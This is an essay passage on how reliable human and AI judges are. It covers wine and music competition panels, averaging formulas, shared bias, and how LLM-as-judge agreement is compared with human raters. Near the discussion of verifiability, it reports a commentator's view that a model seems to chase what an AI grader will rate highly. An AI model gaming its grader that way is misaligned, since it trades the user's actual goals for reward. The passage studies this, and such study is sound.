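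Surveys instead measure what people think of the reviews. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses and preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but also thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

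These ratings show that many people found the AI reviews useful, although the survey was optional and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The ratings are weaker evidence that the AI could decide which papers to accept. Authors are well placed to notice when a criticism misreads their paper, but they are not well placed to judge whether a correct criticism justifies rejection. At NeurIPS 2021, the median author estimated that their paper had about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 26% of papers.

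## What do more judges fix? Panels in wine, music and sport

Peer reviewers almost never score the same paper twice, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree because they are inconsistent or because their standards differ. Wine judges are easier to test, because an organiser can serve them several glasses of the same wine without telling them. The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to use more of them, and competitions in wine, music and sport have long done this.

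### One wine in three glasses

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

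Even a judge who gives a wine its usual medal 70% of the time will give that medal to all three glasses only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. If all the judges had been that consistent, about a third of them would have passed, but only a tenth did.

The wine and the judge's general taste stayed the same between glasses, so most of this inconsistency must be rater noise. Some of it may come from the neighbouring wines, since an average wine can get an above-average rating if it follows a poor one (Parncutt, 2018, *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*). The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, much as the NeurIPS committees agreed more on weak papers than on the best ones.

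Whole competitions also disagree with each other. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes another study by Hodgson, of more than 4,000 wines in 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47% won a gold medal, but 84% of those winners got no award in another competition. Luck alone could produce a figure like 47%. If every competition gave gold to a random 10% of entries, a wine that entered six would win at least one gold with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. This doesn't prove that the real medals were random, but a buyer can learn little from a gold medal without knowing how many competitions the wine entered.

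### What averaging can do

If judges' errors are mostly noise, averaging several judges should help, and there is a formula for how much. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. If one judge's ratings have a reliability of r, then for the average of k judges

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the intraclass correlation, r. If r is 0.34, then 34% of the variance in one judge's scores comes from the things rated and 66% is noise. Averaging the scores of k judges divides the noise variance by k and doesn't change the variance from the things rated. For three judges, reliability is therefore 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66 / 3), or 0.61, the same figures as for the NIH reviewers. Ten judges would reach 0.84, but each extra judge adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 18.

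The formula assumes that the judges are equally good and that their errors are independent. When the errors aren't independent, its predictions can be too high. The same reasoning predicted a correlation of 0.75 between the two NeurIPS committees in 2014, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

### Trimmed scores and audits

A plain average gives one strongly biased judge a lot of influence. Suppose five skating judges think a routine deserves 8.7, 8.8, 8.9, 8.9 and 9.0, for an average of 8.86. If one of the judges who thought 8.9 comes from the skater's country and gives 9.8 instead, the average rises to 9.04, which could easily decide a medal.

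To limit this, figure skating uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. In the example, the biased score raises the trimmed mean only from 8.87 to 8.90. But if the other judge whose honest score was 8.9 also gives 9.8, trimming removes only one of the two inflated scores, and the result is 9.20. Trimming can also discard the score of a judge who noticed a real fault that everyone else missed.

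Organisers can also audit judges by comparing each judge's scores with the average of the rest of the panel over a season. A judge who scores every skater 0.1 points above the panel is just lenient, which does little harm if the same judges score everyone. A judge who scores most skaters 0.1 points above the panel but skaters from their own country 0.5 above it probably favours their own country.

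This kind of audit treats the panel's collective judgment as the truth. If most of the panel favors famous skaters, a judge who doesn't will look biased. Methods for estimating each rater's accuracy have a similar weakness. Judges who know about the audit also have a reason to give the scores they expect from their colleagues.

Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, instead compares each judge's scores with that judge's own other scores. He suggests that an expert judge should reach 0.7 on weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in the two studies he considered would qualify. Judges don't need to agree with each other to meet this standard, but a judge who consistently preferred sweeter wines for no good reason could still meet it.

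### When every judge hears the same order

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium is a good test for an error that a whole jury shares. Twelve finalists perform in random order, two each evening for six evenings. If the jury responded only to talent, musicians in every slot should do equally well over many competitions.

Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the panel's rankings were related to when musicians played. Those who played first were less likely to rank near the top, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. According to Parncutt, the data covered 120 violinists in ten competitions and 132 pianists in eleven. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, used data from 1956 to 1999 and found an advantage both for playing later in the week and for playing second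 on a given evening. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, suggests that the reason is that every finalist has to play a new concerto, which the judges don't know either. The judges may become less severe as they get used to it.

Nationality is harder to interpret than playing order because nobody assigns it at random. Glejser and Heyndels found that Soviet finalists ranked higher than average before 1990. The jury may have favored them, or they may have been better pianists and violinists.

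If a high ranking itself helps a pianist's career, a winner's later success is weak evidence that the jury chose well. Ginsburgh used the random order, along with gender, to estimate that each place higher in the ranking added about 2.4 points on a 48-point scale of critics' opinions. The estimate is uncertain because gender could affect careers in other ways.

The Queen Elisabeth studies are small, and the competition keeps individual judges' scores secret. *順序は評価を歪めるのか* ("Does order distort evaluation?"), by Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), uses far more data, covering about 390,000 entries to Japan's largest piano competition from 2004 to 2022. Five judges score each pianist. They know the pianists only by number, can't see each other's scores and may not discuss them. A computer randomizes the playing order.

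Even in the average of all five judges' scores, the first pianist scored 0.117 standard deviations below those who played eleventh or later. The penalty for playing early fell quickly over the next few pianists. It was at least twice as large for most slots in groups of nine or fewer. The effect is small, but it can decide whether a pianist close to the cut-off goes through.

Asakawa and colleagues think the judges avoid extreme scores until they know the standard of the group. Nerves might also make the first pianist play worse, although other studies have found order effects in judgements of written documents, where nerves can't be the cause. More experienced judges showed little or no improvement. In 2023 the researchers ran a randomised trial in which some judges received a leaflet and a five-minute video about the problem. They found no strong evidence that this helped overall, though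 it seemed to roughly halve the effect in the advanced classes.

Larger panels have the same problem. At New Wave, a pop song contest, 10 to 15 judges hold up their scores right after each performance. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) analysed 576 performances and found that going last instead of first improved a singer's expected rank by about 19 percentile points. Some of that gain could reflect better performances, because later singers may try harder after watching the others. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that later skaters also scored higher at the World and European figure skating championships.

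More judges can even make the result less fair when they share a bias, because averaging their scores reduces the random error that sometimes offsets the bias but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose every judge scores the first pianist 0.1 points too low, and each judge's scores also have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the first pianist plays exactly as well as a later one, she will get the lower score 56% of the time from one judge, 62% of the time from a panel of five and 84% of the time from a panel of fifty.

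The same limit applies to a whole set of ratings. In the example where r is 0.34, suppose that merit accounts for 24% of the variance in one judge's scores and an unrelated shared bias for 10%. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same reliability as before, because it counts both as agreement. But

correlation with merit = √(0.24 / (0.34 + 0.66 / k))

| Judges | Reliability | Correlation with merit, no shared bias | Correlation with merit, shared bias |
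|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

With the shared bias, the correlation can never exceed 0.84, however many judges there are.

A better solution is to show each judge the recordings in a different random order, so that they don't share the bias. The penalty would then fall on different pianists, and averaging the judges' scores would shrink it like any other noise. Using one random order for all the judges gives each pianist an equal chance of a bad slot, but the judges would still share a bias against whoever got it.

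Changing the order would not remove other biases. Parncutt describes experiments in which people rated videos that combined the same soundtrack with different performers. In one, black and female performers got lower ratings on average. Adding more judges with the same prejudice would make the average rating more precise, but no less biased. Having judges listen without watching would help, but they would miss gestures that many musicians consider part of a performance.

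### Panels of AI judges

Language models make large panels cheap, and evaluators often take agreement between models as a sign that their scores are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five AI judges rated every answer on three criteria, including task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check. The table shows the average correlation between two individual raters.

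| Criterion | Two models | Two humans | A model and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the last two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as well as the humans did, but they agreed much less with the humans. An evaluator couldn't tell this from the first column alone.

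Mukherjee and colleagues also tested larger panels. They compared the models' average score with the average of two human raters, then compared the third human with the same two. They report the results as angles, which convert to these approximate correlations:

| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited models (projected) | One human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
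| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two models were enough to beat one human on task quality. On the other criteria, even an unlimited number of similar models would not match one human, though the projected gap for hallucinations is too small to mean much.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows that noise can't explain the results for linguistic acceptability. The average of five models should have a reliability of about 0.73 and the average of two humans about 0.53. If both groups were measuring the same quality, their averages should correlate at about √(0.73 × 0.53) = 0.62, but the actual figure was 0.38. The models share something that the humans don't. (The humans may have biases of their own, so this doesn't show which group was right.)

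Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that checkability makes the difference is less certain. They had only one checkable criterion, and they class hallucinations as subjective, although whether an answer contains made-up information is often a question of fact. The results also varied by language. The correlation between models exceeded their correlation with humans by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

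*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a panel of judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message from each. A careful chatbot should then ask for the missing information or admit uncertainty. Four models replied to each conversation, and the judges decided whether the 200 replies were appropriately cautious.

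Using judges from several companies did help with one bias. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident. This was partly because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, but there was also some evidence that the judges favored models from their own company. An evaluator can avoid this favoritism by excluding the judge made by the same company as the model being judged.

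The panel did not correct the leniency its judges shared. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided. The clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the replies, while the AI judges approved 66% to 84%. All four AI judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 26% of them and the more lenient clinician rejected 16%.

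Agreement with the stricter clinician depended on how Afrasyab combined the votes. Kappa was 0.30 when two of the four votes were enough to approve a reply and 0.56 when approval had to be unanimous. Grok 4.3, the strictest judge, reached 0.55 on its own, so requiring unanimity may have raised agreement only because it made the panel stricter. With only 50 replies, these differences could also be due to chance.

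How lenient the panel looks also depends on which clinician it is compared with. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. The test was flawed because 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind these replies could still be answered after the cut. But the gap between the AI judges and the majority of the human raters, who included Afrasyab, was wider on the clinical questions that did lack information (29 percentage points, compared with 21 overall).

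Mukherjee and colleagues recommend showing AI judges examples that people have rated instead of adding more judges. They tried this with a separate set of health questions. The best judge, a trained model that also saw such examples, had a correlation of 0.18 with the human ratings, which is still very low but higher than the 0.12 for GPT-5.5.

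## What does it mean for AI to match human agreement?

Mukherjee and colleagues' correlation of 0.18 is worse if the human raters agreed closely with each other than if they often disagreed. Evaluators therefore often compare how well the AI agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. If the two figures are similar, they conclude that the AI can do a human rater's job. OpenAI made this comparison for both GDPval and HealthBench.

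The usual source for the practice is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers at a time. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the initial questions, without the follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

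These figures leave out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that flipped counted as a tie, so leaving out ties removed its least stable verdicts. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% and 67%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated agreement on the same benchmark and found it was lower for GPT-4 than for humans, at 67% against 83%, or 0.40 against 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha. So GPT-4 was slightly above the human level or somewhat below it, depending on the calculation.

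### Pooled labels and single raters

Zheng and colleagues' main comparison at least used one-to-one agreement on both sides, between the AI judge and one person and between one person and another. Later work often doesn't. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the standard that a judge is reliable if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The paper's benchmark tests whether models can find mathematical laws in scientific data, and AI judges do part of the scoring. One judge decides whether a formula that a model wrote from memory has the same form as the published one. Five researchers relabelled 135 of its decisions. The judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.77, and the average kappa between two researchers was 0.76.

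An AI judge has an advantage when it is compared with the majority vote of five people while each person is compared with only one other person. The majority vote contains much less noise than one person's answer, so it is easier to agree with. If five raters choose the better of two proposals, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

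| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two raters | 68% |
| One rater and the majority of the other four | 74% |
| An AI judge that is right 80% of the time and the majority of all five | 77% |

The AI judge is exactly as accurate as the humans, but it seems to beat them by more than eight points. A judge that was right only 70% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of pairs, and so would seem to match the humans.

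The same reasoning suggests what a sixth researcher might have scored in the study by Huang and colleagues. If the errors were independent and the two answers equally common, a kappa of 0.76 between individuals implies about 0.87 between a new researcher and the majority of the five. The judge's 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.88, so it may have been as good as a researcher, but the published comparison doesn't show that it was. (Huang and colleagues also compared their judges with each researcher individually and found kappas from 0.66 to 0.88, which is better support for their claim.)

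The second row of the table is the held-out human baseline. The evaluator removes one rater, measures that rater's agreement with the pooled label of the others, and repeats this for every rater. This is a much fairer standard for an AI scored against a pooled label. It still favors the AI slightly, because the AI is scored against a label pooled from one more person.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) uses this baseline for an AI judge that scored 168 images. The judge correlated at 0.70 with the average of four people, while each person correlated with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66. Comparing the judge with an average of four people rather than three probably explains about 0.02 of its lead. The researchers also chose images that evenly covered the judge's range of scores, which tends to raise its correlations more than those between people. The judge may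 well have been as good as a fifth person, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks.

Another solution is to avoid pooling. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI replies, compared its judge with each of six people separately and found a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and a person, against 0.76 between two people.

### Three software benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied both fair comparisons to three existing software engineering benchmarks. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of computer code. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to a program, on how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. For each benchmark, the paper used the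 AI judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison. The pooled label is the median rating.

| What people rated | Two humans | AI and one human | One human and the rest of the panel | AI and the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
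| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
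| Code readability | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The first two columns of figures show the pairwise comparison, and the last two show the matched comparison. The AI judges were below the human level in every row of both comparisons. In the pairwise comparison, only the readability gap could easily be due to chance.

The usual comparison is between the first and last columns of figures. It would have put the AI ahead on the reasons in commit messages (0.75 against 0.69) and on readability (0.28 against 0.18). In the other seven rows, the AI was behind even with the unfair advantage this comparison gives it, so the choice of baseline changed the result in two of the nine rows.

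He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and two systems in which several AI agents combine their ratings. None of these newer judges was consistently better than the original ones, and across whole benchmarks they nearly always scored significantly below the held-out human baseline. The exceptions were on readability, where the two multi-agent systems scored 0.52 and 0.46 against 0.40 for a held-out student, and on conciseness, where one of them roughly matched the baseline.

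These results don't show that the newer models judge code badly. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5 had an alpha of −0.01 with the panel, but it can probably tell a concise summary from a wordy one. It may have used the five-point scale differently from the raters, and even a constant difference in strictness lowers alpha. The newer models also used prompts that the original researchers had written for older models. He and colleagues didn't test more recent models such as GPT-6 or Opus 5.5.

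### Items that people disagree about

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between easy and hard items. When six raters judged how well commit messages described the change, they all gave the same score for only 8.5% of the messages. To show these differences, *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends reporting an AI judge's agreement separately for items with high and low human agreement. When evaluators do this, the AI often appears to beat humans on the items with low human agreement.

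On the contested half of the commit messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label for "why" was 0.63, while the humans' alpha with each other was 0.40. Most of this lead came from using the pooled label, because a held-out human reached 0.57 against it. The remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant. When He and colleagues used three raters to pick the contested messages and the other three to score them, the lead shrank to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, so it was probably about as good as a human on these messages.

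On contested code summaries, the AI still agreed with the panel more than the held-out humans did. For content, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 with the panel in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out humans were close to 0. The lead comes from how He and colleagues picked the summaries. A summary that three people rate 2, 3 and 5 counts as contested because their ratings differ, so those three are bound to show poor agreement on it. The AI's ratings were not used in the selection, so its agreement isn't limited in this way, and it may well give the middle rating of 3.

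To test this explanation, He and colleagues set aside one of the three human ratings, used the other two to pick the contested summaries, and scored the third as if it came from an AI judge. The human rating beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage on contested items is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgement, since an ordinary rater gets a larger one.

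### A test for replacing a rater

The held-out baseline doesn't set how close to the human level an AI has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add a pass mark. The evaluator removes each rater in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater came closer to the remaining raters. The model beats a rater if a statistical test shows that it came closer often enough, after an allowance for being cheaper. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.

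The result depends heavily on the allowance. Suppose that on 1,000 items an expert comes closer to the colleagues on 250, the model comes closer on 100, and they tie on 650. The expert is ahead by 15 percentage points, but with an allowance of 0.2 the model counts as beating the expert. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, the models they examined almost always passed above 0.3 and almost always failed below 0.05. Passing therefore means that a model is good enough for its price, which is sensible to test but is a weaker claim than matching an expert.

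With the recommended allowances and no worked examples in the prompt, all six models tested failed on data from MT-Bench. They included GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 model that Zheng and colleagues had reported agreed well with humans. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because the data covered only 120 comparisons with about two raters each, so the "remaining raters" were usually one person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to cases where different people rated different items. It checks how much a panel's agreement falls when a model's rating replaces one of the human ratings. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

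The base-rate problem can also affect the alternative annotator test. When models rated the consistency of SummEval summaries, only a small Mistral model passed without worked examples. Human raters had given 89% of the summaries a 5, and only the Mistral model gave 5s at a similar rate. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight.

They also prove that when raters choose between categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure, even if the majority is sometimes wrong.

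### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Some researchers treat human agreement as the most a model could achieve. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) calculates an "upper bound" for models from how well one person's answers match everyone's pooled answers, and says a model might exceed it because the bound is only an estimate. But a model could also exceed the bound by making fewer mistakes than the person.

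When two raters disagree, either of them may have slipped. A judge that never slips disagrees with a rater only when the rater does. Suppose two raters choose between two answers, and each independently makes an error with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement between raters = (1 − e)² + e²

If they agree 77% of the time, as the *TASTE* labels did with other researchers' preferences, e is about 13%. A judge that was always right would then match one rater's label about 87% of the time. In general,

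highest expected agreement for an accurate judge = (1 + √(2 × agreement between raters − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between two raters | Error rate of each | Agreement of a perfect judge with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 77% | 13% | 87% |
| 81% | 11% | 89% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |

A model that reaches the human level on a benchmark like *TASTE* may still have ten percentage points to gain, but one that reaches 87% can't improve its score any further, even though 13% of its answers seem to be wrong. For LMCA, which is scored by correlation, Cooper and colleagues estimate the equivalent maximum to be 85 out of 100.

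We can also use the formula for two raters to estimate a judge's accuracy. On MT-Bench, people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with GPT-4 85% of the time. If errors were independent, the people would have been right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94%.

That is hard to believe of GPT-4 in 2023. Zheng and colleagues also had it compare chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. It failed in only three of the 20 when it worked out its own answer first and used that as a reference. Most MT-Bench questions have no reference answer to check against, so GPT-4 and the graduate students could have made the same mistakes on them, which would have raised their agreement.

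### When raters share a bias

The 87% figure assumes that raters err independently. If their errors tend to coincide, they agree more often than independent raters of the same accuracy would, so their accuracy is at most 87%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves upper bounds of this kind for raters whose accuracy nobody can observe.

Suppose the raters all favor proposals that sound ambitious, and this leads them to prefer the worse proposal in 20% of pairs. Each rater also departs from this common view at random 13% of the time. Two raters still agree on 77% of pairs, exactly as before, so nothing in their ratings reveals the bias. But the scores of AI judges now mean something quite different:

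| Judge | How often it is right | Agreement with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 72% |
| Another rater from the same group | 72% | 77% |
| Shares the raters' bias but never slips | 80% | 87% |

The perfect judge now gets the lowest score. An evaluator would conclude that it is slightly worse than a human and prefer the judge that repeats the raters' bias. Adding more raters increases this problem. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the perfect judge would score 80% and the biased one 100%.

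Human raters can share a bias because they were all told the same thing. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models for three tasks. Some saw a page that described their model as better or worse than it was. People who expected a better model rated it as more intelligent before they used it, and the gap narrowed afterwards but didn't close. The quality of their work with the model depended on which model they actually had. If everyone on a panel had read the same flattering description, their ratings could agree well and all be too high. An AI judge that hadn't read it would then seem too harsh.

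(Morabito and colleagues needed a judge of their own to measure the quality of the work, and used GPT-5. They support that choice by reporting that it correlated with people about as well as people correlated with each other.)

### Below, at and above the human level

An AI that scores below the held-out human baseline disagrees with the panel more than a typical member does. It may be making more mistakes, applying a different standard, or avoiding a bias that the raters share. An evaluator can narrow down these explanations by running the AI several times on the same items, because inconsistent judgments are at least partly noise. The result also depends on the panel, as Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed.

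An AI at the human level could replace one of the raters without changing the panel's agreement much. That is useful to know if the evaluator wants the panel's opinion, but the evaluator learns little from it about whether the AI is right. In the example with the shared bias, any judge that always gives the same answer to the same pair, and departs from the raters' common view on 13% of pairs, will agree with one rater 77% of the time. That judge is right on 93% of pairs if it departs only where the common view is wrong, and on 67% if it departs only where the common view is correct.

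A score above the human level shows that an AI predicts the panel better than one of its members can. The AI may be less noisy than a person, or it may have learned the panel's biases particularly well. Even an accurate judge should not be able to exceed the attainable maximum, so a score above it suggests a problem with the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this a fixed rule. It estimates the maximum from one half of the raters and scores models against the other half. It treats a score clearly above the maximum as a sign that the estimate is too low, that the model has seen the test labels, or that the calculations of the maximum and the score don't match.

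Evaluators sometimes describe AI judges' agreement with each other as "human level", but this agreement shows even less. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the study of scientific laws) describes the agreement among its five AI judges of emotional support as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling", but the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40.

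A superhuman judge can therefore get the same score as a mediocre one. One way to investigate is to show raters the cases where the AI disagreed with them. While collecting votes for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's explanation when its choice differed from theirs. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have been correcting a mistake, while others may have been persuaded by a fluent argument. A better test would also show people arguments for their original choice, without saying which arguments came from the AI, and measure how often they changed their minds.

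## Is AI catching up on unverifiable tasks?

To tell whether AI is improving at a task, evaluators have to compare successive models, because one comparison with a panel of experts can't show a trend. Progress has been fast on verifiable software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures it with a "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks. The rate of progress is much harder to measure where nobody can check the answer, and there are good reasons to expect it to be slower there.

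### Why researchers expect a gap

Developers train models to code and do maths largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Training on 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, for example, requires 64,000 checks. A program could run these fairly quickly if the tasks were coding problems. Expert grading would take much longer. GDPval's graders spent an hour or more on each comparison, and at one hour per attempt, one person would need about 32 years of full-time work.

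In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five things that help: people agree on what a good answer is, they can check an answer quickly, they can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku meets at least the first four conditions. The researchers could rank the *TASTE* proposals, but the other conditions were mostly missing because grading was slow and the researchers often disagreed.

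Using a language model as the grader is fast and cheap, but training then rewards whatever that model rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's impression, but this kind of failure is to be expected if developers train a model against a judge whose ratings only loosely match quality.

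The counter-argument is that skills carry over from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. A model that has learned to find the false step in a proof may also get better at finding the false step in a philosophical argument, even if no program can confirm that the step is false. Many unverifiable tasks also have verifiable parts, such as whether a proposal describes earlier work correctly. If enough skill carries over, AI will improve at both kinds of task, though it may lag on the unverifiable ones.

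Forecasts can depend heavily on how much of AI's progress on verifiable tasks carries over to unverifiable ones. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), the LessWrong writer ronbodkin distinguishes two kinds of research judgement. One is judging whether the result of a small experiment will hold at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether the metric they are improving reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves six times as fast at the first kind as at the second, the forecast has it overtaking top experts in February 2029. If it improves equally fast at both, the date is June 2027. The sixfold difference is an assumption, so the forecast is not evidence of how much progress carries over.

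There was a gap in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, as quoted by Cooper and colleagues, found that AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". It also cited public anecdotes in which agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and they can easily try many approaches.

### The same work graded twice

A model may do better on a coding test than on judging proposals simply because judging proposals is harder. The cleanest way to measure the verifiability gap is to have both a program and a person grade the same piece of work.

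In a small study published in August 2025, METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, on 18 real requests from two large open-source software projects. Human programmers had already completed the requests and written tests for the results. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be added to the projects as they stood.

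That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. If half of all submissions that pass the tests were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain none that were good enough about 6% of the time. METR also estimated that the four needed an average of only 26 minutes of further work, on a set of tasks that had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each.

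All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. A program can check formatting, but the benchmark's tests didn't. Some of the gap therefore came from requirements that the tests left out, and better tests could have removed that part. Whether documentation is clear enough is more of a judgement.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now long out of date. METR has since found that many AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, would not have been merged either, so the problem wasn't limited to those two projects. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in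 its comparison.

The rise from none of 15 to about half suggests that AI has become much better at writing code that people would accept, but the tasks and grading differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. These scores also don't show whether the gap between passing tests and being good enough to merge has narrowed. If Fable 5.2's code passed ordinary tests on 90% of the same tasks, the gap would be about 41 percentage points, slightly more than the 38 points in METR's study. But the gap would have shrunk as a share of the code that passed, because more than half of that code would now be good enough to merge, up from none.

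### Tasks from people's jobs

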